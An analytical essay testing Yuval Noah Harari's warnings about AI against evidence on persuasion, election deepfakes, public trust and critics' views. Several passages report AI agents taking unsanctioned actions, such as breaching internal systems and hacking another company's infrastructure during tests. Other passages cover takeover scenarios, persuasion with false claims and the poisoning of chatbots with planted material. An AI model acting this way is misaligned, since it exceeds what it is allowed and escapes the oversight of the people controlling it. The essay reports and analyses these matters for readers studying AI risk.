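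Harari is right that AI can persuade people, but probably wrong about how. He thinks it will befriend them and tell them the right story. In the experiments, the AI won by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with champion debaters who had practised against it. People also found this version more human. Propagandists who want to use fake humans therefore face a trade-off, because an AI is most persuasive when it writes 300 words in under a second, but then it hardly passes for a person. Even so, one operator could run thousands of copies of the slower version.

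The most worrying finding for democracy is that the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. If this holds outside the laboratory, the people who build and instruct the AI largely determine whether its audience becomes better or worse informed.

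In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that AI can change beliefs for the better. They asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI then argued against it using evidence specific to what each person had written. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Other experiments, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, have used AI to talk people *into* conspiracy beliefs. The evidence therefore supports Harari's claim that AI can change political views, but it doesn't show whether the changes will damage democracy.

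### Did AI content sway elections?

In his April 2023 essay for The Economist, Harari asked readers to imagine how AI that could mass-produce political content and fake news would affect the 2024 American presidential race. He didn't predict a particular outcome, so nobody can prove him wrong outright, but he clearly expected the effect to be large.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election, as the IET reported in *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The American race had far more, though the institute still called the volume "relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told the British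 Parliament that there was no conclusive evidence that AI disinformation had meaningfully affected any election result that year. He explained that influencers and politicians spread much more falsehood without AI, and that the people who watched deepfakes often already agreed with them.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed every case in a worldwide collection of AI use in the 2024 elections and found that half weren't deceptive. They estimated that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI, and argued that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, arguing that people share political content mainly to signal which side they are on.

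PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that AI did not drive the claim that immigrants were eating pets or the falsehoods about hurricane relief, which spread in the last weeks of the American campaign. The best-known AI fake of the year was a robocall in January that imitated President Biden's voice. A street magician made it in 20 minutes for $1, and the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. Such penalties may explain some of the restraint. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious or promotional to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

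All of this research covers only the AI content that somebody noticed. It would miss a perfect fake or a voter's private conversation with a chatbot, and Harari worries about such conversations at least as much as he does about fakes. Still, a large effect on the 2024 race ought to have left some trace, and researchers who looked for one found very little.

American campaigns used AI far more before the midterm elections of November 2026 than they had in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 adverts made or enhanced with AI by May. By early September it had found at least 164, with spending of just under $80 million, according to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In October the count reached 220 adverts and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies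 the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). In the September count, 69 percent of the adverts carried no notice that they used AI. But not all of these adverts were deceptive, because the project also counts those that used AI only to improve the footage.

Javaid (2026) states the result in the headline, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican candidates and groups had paid for 80 percent of the adverts in the September count, and Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas and one of the most deepfaked politicians of the campaign, won.

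But election results are a poor test of advertising. The adverts may have won some votes for a party that was losing for other reasons, or they may have lost it votes, which FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests is possible. Finding out which happened takes experiments or detailed voter data. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers who met in Washington days before the vote still considered basic questions about AI's effectiveness in elections unanswered.

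The evidence therefore contradicts Harari's warning about 2024, and early evidence from 2026 points the same way, though less firmly. Nobody can yet test his other forecast from 2023, that AI might be running the presidential race by 2028.

### Has trust fallen because of AI?

Americans' trust in the news media has fallen, but most of the decline came before generative AI was widely used. The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since the 1970s how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The share with at least a fair amount of trust fell 38 points, from 72 percent in 1976 to 34 percent in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It fell another 6 points, to 28 percent, by 2025.

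The last six points were lost quickly, but changes of this size also happen without AI. Trust in the media fell by eight points between 2015 and 2016, then recovered within a year. Trust between strangers has followed a different pattern. In the General Social Survey, a long-running academic study, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46 percent in 1972 to 34 percent in 2018. The Pew Research Center found 34 percent again in 2023 and 2024, after hundreds of millions of people had begun using chatbots.

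Trust was already declining and would probably have kept falling without AI, so a further drop is weak evidence that AI is eroding it. To blame AI, researchers would have to show that trust fell faster than it otherwise would have, for example by comparing similar towns or age groups that saw different amounts of AI content. Harari could reply that he counts social media algorithms as a primitive kind of AI, which would move the starting date back to around 2010, but the decline began more than thirty years before that. Including social media also makes the claim harder to test, because its spread coincided with the spread of smartphones and a financial crisis, among other things.

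Experiments avoid this problem because researchers control who sees what. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more people unsure than deceived, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. This is close to what Harari predicts, but lower trust in news on social media is much less serious than a collapse of trust, and could be healthy.

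Politicians can exploit the same doubt by calling a real recording fake. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when people had seen it on video. The experiments predate the spread of convincing AI video, so false denials of video may work better now. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily thinks dismissing real evidence as fake is the main harm from deepfakes, according to *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), but this is his expert judgement rather than a measured result.

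People can also make such accusations sincerely. During the 2024 British election, rumours spread that a Reform UK candidate didn't exist because his profile picture looked as if AI had edited it. He was real, and he received online abuse. Stockwell blames exaggerated talk about AI for encouraging such theories, and warns that too much speculation could damage confidence in elections. Harari has told large audiences that they may soon be unable to tell who is real, and that warning may contribute a little to the problem even if it is correct.

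This evidence does not settle his claim. Deepfakes can make people doubt true material, but nobody has shown that AI has lowered trust across a whole society.

### Is trust moving to AI?

Only 1 percent of Americans surveyed in 2026 by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation named AI as their most credible source of election information, according to Xinhua. A Siena University and New York Times poll in May found that 16 percent of registered voters considered AI mostly good and 35 percent mostly bad, according to FiftyPlusOne.

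Neither question quite measures the shift in trust from humans to machines that Harari forecasts. People who trust a chatbot almost as much as their newspaper would still name the newspaper as most credible, and people can think AI is bad for the world but still believe what it tells them about a candidate. A better survey would ask the same people every year how much they trust chatbots, journalists, officials and their neighbours.

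People seem to act rather differently from what they say. In the consultants' survey, one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race on the ballot, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI summary in a search engine. Many of those who had seen a summary never chose to consult AI, because it appeared above their search results. Campaigns have noticed. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson said, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," and allies of both parties are studying how to influence chatbots' answers about candidates.

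This kind of reliance could matter even if people never come to trust AI very much. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated some of its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who doubted the video and asked a chatbot about it might have come away more convinced. Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025) had already warned that people were planting false material online for chatbots to pick up.

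The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that most of them couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

Harari's forecast could therefore still prove right or wrong. The surveys show that Americans do not currently believe machines over people, but many are starting to get political information from AI.

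## How do AI safety researchers and sceptics read his position?

Safety researchers have mostly treated Harari as an ally, and few seem to have argued with him about which danger comes first. Sceptics say he exaggerates how far AI acts on its own, blames it for what people and companies do, and doesn't know enough about the technology.

### Allies, and the charge of distraction

Harari and Yoshua Bengio first spoke to each other on 24 May 2023, at a business conference in Montreal that Harari joined by video. *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future*, an account from Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, shows them agreeing on nearly everything, but for different reasons. Bengio thought society had to prepare for the worst case because nobody knows whether machines as intelligent as people are a few years or several decades away. Harari was concerned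 about how slowly societies learn. He made the comparison with industrial society that he would repeat in London that September, and said that with AI "we won't get a second chance". He called AI "an existential risk for humanity" and asked above all for time.

Harari also made an argument in Montreal that reconciles his two warnings. He argued that the only realistic way to save humankind "is first of all to save democracy", because only democracies have the checks to notice a mistake and correct it. He can therefore put democracy first because people need it to deal with everything else, without thinking that losing it is the worst that could happen. The weakness of this argument is that repairing a democracy takes decades, and there may be only a few years if Bengio's shorter estimate is right.

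Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a more general case for worrying about both when the center published its extinction statement that month, though he wasn't answering Harari. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them.

He was responding to a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had made it in March 2023, in a statement against the pause letter that Harari signed, though they didn't single him out.

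Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Overall, people worried much more about these present harms than about catastrophe. Fabrizio Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and Hendrycks had said almost the same.

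This is good evidence about what ordinary readers worry about, but weaker evidence about politics, where the complaint is strongest. That is because a legislator can worry about both dangers and still have time for only one bill.

Extinction warnings may also fail to move people for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and cannot picture themselves in the story. They found that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, Harari's warnings about fake friends and fake voters would work better in a campaign than the doomed aeroplane analogy in his New York Times essay, though that wouldn't show which danger is greater.

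### "They are idiots"

Safety researchers have most reason to object to Harari's 2024 case against a robot rebellion. The following objection is one they make generally, and none seems to have put it to him directly.

In autumn 2024 Harari told Gardels that the AIs of the day were not general intelligence: "They are idiots." AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, could not bake a cookie, and a military system that identified Hamas headquarters could not build weapons. Films like *The Terminator* assume an AI that can mine metal, build factories and assemble other robots, and no such AI existed. The "idiot savant" in his Financial Times essay rests on the same premise.

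But the worry about superintelligence was always about future systems. The limits of present ones help show when the danger might arrive, but they are no reason to think it won't. AlphaGo was also an odd example, since it dated from 2016. By 2024 a single chatbot could write code, summarise a contract and give a cookie recipe. Some sceptics had also argued from the limits of current systems. Fortune (2023) quoted Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, dismissing the idea that language models could destroy civilisation, on the grounds that they were "quite stupid".

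The premise has since failed. The leading models of late 2026 are general in the sense Harari meant, and they work as agents that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. They sometimes do things nobody asked for. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached internal systems during testing and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the field has no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

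Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others say training should stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This response poses a problem for the distinction Harari drew in London in 2023, when he urged people to regulate the deployment of AI rather than its development.

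Harari's forecast that no robot army would appear soon has held up so far. The agents broke into computers during tests, and no AI is mining metal to build an army. But the reason he gave for the forecast no longer applies, and an AI that can get into another company's servers has little need of an army. The change strengthens his argument about AI bureaucrats, which he made about narrow systems but which applies at least as well to general ones.

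### Did he change his mind?

In October 2025 Harari backed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text and some signatories' reasons. Harari argued that superintelligence would probably break "the very operating system of human civilization", and that nobody needs it, since controllable tools could provide AI's benefits more safely. The quoted phrase comes almost unchanged from his 2023 essay for The Economist. His demand had become stronger, but he was still describing the loss of a civilisation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell focused on human extinction, pointing out that the technology's own developers see a significant chance of it.

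His language grew more urgent in 2026. In August he told The Economist that AI would take over within ten years if the race continued, though he insisted that this was not inevitable. According to the summary ИноСМИ attached to its translation, he warned that humans could lose control as early as 2028. In a conversation with the journalist Maria Ressa in London on 5 October, he said that nobody has any idea how much time is left. The Nerve published part of the conversation as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), with a headline taken from his remark "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human." He also said in the conversation that he knew of no case in history or evolution of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Chickens don't control humans, he said, and the gap between humans and AI is likely to be at least as big.

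In that remark, he ranks a world that no humans run as worse than a human dictatorship. He had avoided ranking the two dangers in 2023 and 2024. The remark doesn't reverse anything he said earlier, because in Geneva he had called the end of free society the least that would follow from a collapse of trust.

Harari's view seems to have changed less than the danger has. In 2023 he gave humans "five, 10, 30" more years in charge, and his August 2026 figure of ten years falls within that range. In December 2024, only two months after the Financial Times essay, Rediff published a talk he gave in Mumbai under the headline *'AI Might Enslave Or Annihilate Us'* (2024). In a mid-2026 talk, *The next 50 years*, he was still saying that AI would take over through bureaucracy, not killer robots. But the general intelligence he had treated as missing arrived, and he began to campaign against the next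 step.

He does deserve criticism for leaving his 2024 assurance in place. He doesn't seem to have told audiences since then that it has expired.

Harari still rejects a general halt to AI. When Ressa asked whether development should stop or pause, he answered, "This is obviously not what we advocate." He wants people to use existing AI in medicine and transport, and to give up the race to superintelligence, which he called ideological and "almost religious". The pause letter he signed in 2023 set the limit at GPT-4, but the "existing AIs" he now accepts are far more powerful, and some of them took the unsanctioned actions described above. A ban on superintelligence also requires somebody to predict which training run would produce it, and laboratories often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.

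### Does he overstate AI's agency?

Yann LeCun, a machine learning pioneer who then ran AI research at Meta, debated Harari for the French magazine Le Point (Grallet and Pons, 2023, *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*). LeCun compared AI to a knife, which people can use to cook or to kill. Harari replied that a knife cannot decide whether to kill someone or save a life in surgery.

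LeCun had no doubt that machines would one day be at least as intelligent as humans. He expected them to have something like emotions, which Harari thought possible but not inevitable. But LeCun rejected the idea that intelligent machines would want power, and called it "ridiculous" to think a superintelligence would take over the world the minute somebody turned it on. He expected AI to be like a staff of clever assistants, and said that as a manager and professor he tries to work only with people smarter than he is.

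This is a fair counterexample to what Harari said three years later about intelligence and control. Bosses direct employees who are cleverer than they are, but those employees need their wages, live under the same laws and are only slightly cleverer. Harari's comparison with chickens is no better, because chickens didn't build humans or have any say in what humans want. Geoffrey Hinton, Harari's co-author on the Science paper, has suggested that a baby controls its mother. That works because evolution made mothers care about their babies, so the important question is whether developers can make AI care about people. LeCun largely assumed that they can. He also predicted that AI would become more steerable and controllable within two to five years, but the incidents of summer 2026 suggest that control has not kept up with capability.

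Harari sometimes overstates AI's agency. In *The next 50 years* he argued that AI must be an agent because otherwise the hundreds of billions of dollars invested in it would be wasted, but the investment only shows what investors hope for. He also suggested that AI may be language "liberating itself" from the apes who invented it. Language has no desires, and a sceptic who reads that sentence may reasonably discount the ones around it. His working definition of an agent is more modest, requiring only that it make decisions and come up with ideas that nobody gave it. The systems of late 2026 clearly meet that standard, whether or not they want anything.

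Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reviewed the election deepfakes of 2024, develop this scepticism further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), though they were not answering Harari. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, and reject the picture of AI as a separate species. They argue that people confuse intelligence with power. An AI may do very well in tests, but it gains power only when institutions use it, and they adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes can kill.

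This is a serious objection to Harari's argument about AI bureaucrats. If hospitals and courts take decades to hand decisions over to AI, people will have that long to notice what is going wrong. Harari has to show that institutions will adopt AI faster than they can correct its mistakes. Adoption is certainly fast in some places. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic makes heavy use of an unreleased model for coding and agentic work. But an AI company is about the least cautious adopter there is, and a court may behave very differently.

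Narayanan and Kapoor list the erosion of social trust, Harari's other worry, among AI's large-scale risks, along with democratic backsliding. They say that if AI is a normal technology, such risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones. They would presumably agree with his warning about democracy but not the one about superintelligence.

### Does he blame machines for what people do?

In Le Point, Harari gave his usual example of Facebook's algorithms spreading hate without any manager asking for it, and added that changing them now would not easily reverse the effects. He believed they had helped elect Donald Trump, which could not be undone. LeCun replied that the description fitted Facebook in about 2015. He said the company had since completely changed its ranking system because people were unhappy with the results, and now used AI to help take down hate speech. He added that Facebook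 had asked democratic governments to define acceptable content and that only France had engaged with the question. LeCun was defending his employer, but if the company could redesign the algorithm, it was responsible for what the algorithm did before. The lasting effects Harari described are a reason to act earlier next time, and they don't reduce the company's responsibility.

The economist Pierre Lemieux, replying on Econlib in May 2023 to Harari's Economist essay, was more worried about governments. He found Harari's argument more sophisticated than the usual scare, and agreed that humanity is in a race between building something like intelligence and educating people well enough not to fall for it. But he thought Harari's proposal for a regulator, modelled on the one that approves drugs, would hand AI to the strongmen most likely to abuse it. He wanted AI left free and spread among many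 owners, which would make a monopoly on power less likely but dangerous systems harder to recall. Harari prefers democratic regulators, but this meets Lemieux's objection only while the countries they serve remain democracies.

Harari has blamed people all along. He told the Montreal audience that "the problem is us, not AI", and by 2026 he was blaming companies directly. The headline of Abe (2026), *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia*, attributes to him the view that compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to big technology companies. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026) introduces a Lisbon interview by the same journalist as an explanation of why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. In the August interview with The Economist, Harari mocked Elon Musk for talking as if the richest man in the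 world and head of a major AI company could do nothing about a takeover he predicts. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, also attacks technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable, so Harari and some of the sceptics agree on this point.

His best reply concerns legal personhood. Asked in *The next 50 years* which decision humanity could never take back, he pointed to granting AI legal personhood, which he said Argentina's government had just announced it would do. An AI with that status could own a company, hold a bank account and sue people, with no human involved. Without it, a person or a company still has to answer for what the AI does, just as the law holds owners liable for their dogs' bites even though the dogs decide for themselves whether to bite.

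### Does he know enough about AI?

Splice Today's review of *Nexus*, *Yuval Noah Harari Cries Wolf In His New Book On AI* (2024), says Harari knows enough to fear AI but "not enough to make his arguments stick", and predicts that his doomsday scenarios will never happen. The Atlantic (2024) focuses on his standing as a kind of guru in Silicon Valley, where Bill Gates endorsed *Sapiens* and Mark Zuckerberg promoted it. That standing has little to do with expertise in machine learning.

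Another review, Robinson's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, makes the familiar point that AI only simulates thought. This does little to weaken Harari's argument, because he separates intelligence from consciousness. He told LeCun that nobody thinks AlphaGo is happy when it wins. Similarly, an agent can break into a server even if it only simulates planning to do so.

The general charge has some merit. Harari doubled a survey figure, described cryptocurrency as money made by AI, and used a 2016 Go program to illustrate the AI of 2024. But his most important technical mistake was underestimating AI, while his reviewers accuse him of overestimating it. Lemieux also underestimated AI. He doubted that artificial minds could advance quickly, partly because training costs were growing faster than intelligence, but AI improved much faster than he expected.

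Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*, which is about LeCun rather than Harari, argues that experts have often been certain their inventions were safe until people died, and that scholars of society should therefore have an equal say. That argument gives Harari some claim to be heard. Carole Cadwalladr, the journalist who hosted his October event, describes herself as sceptical of "AI doomers" but credits him with correctly diagnosing the threat from Silicon Valley in 2015. A historian's training helps much less in judging what AI will be able to do in two years. For that he relies on people like Bengio, Hinton and Russell, and his claim that AIs were idiots shows the risk of not relying on them.
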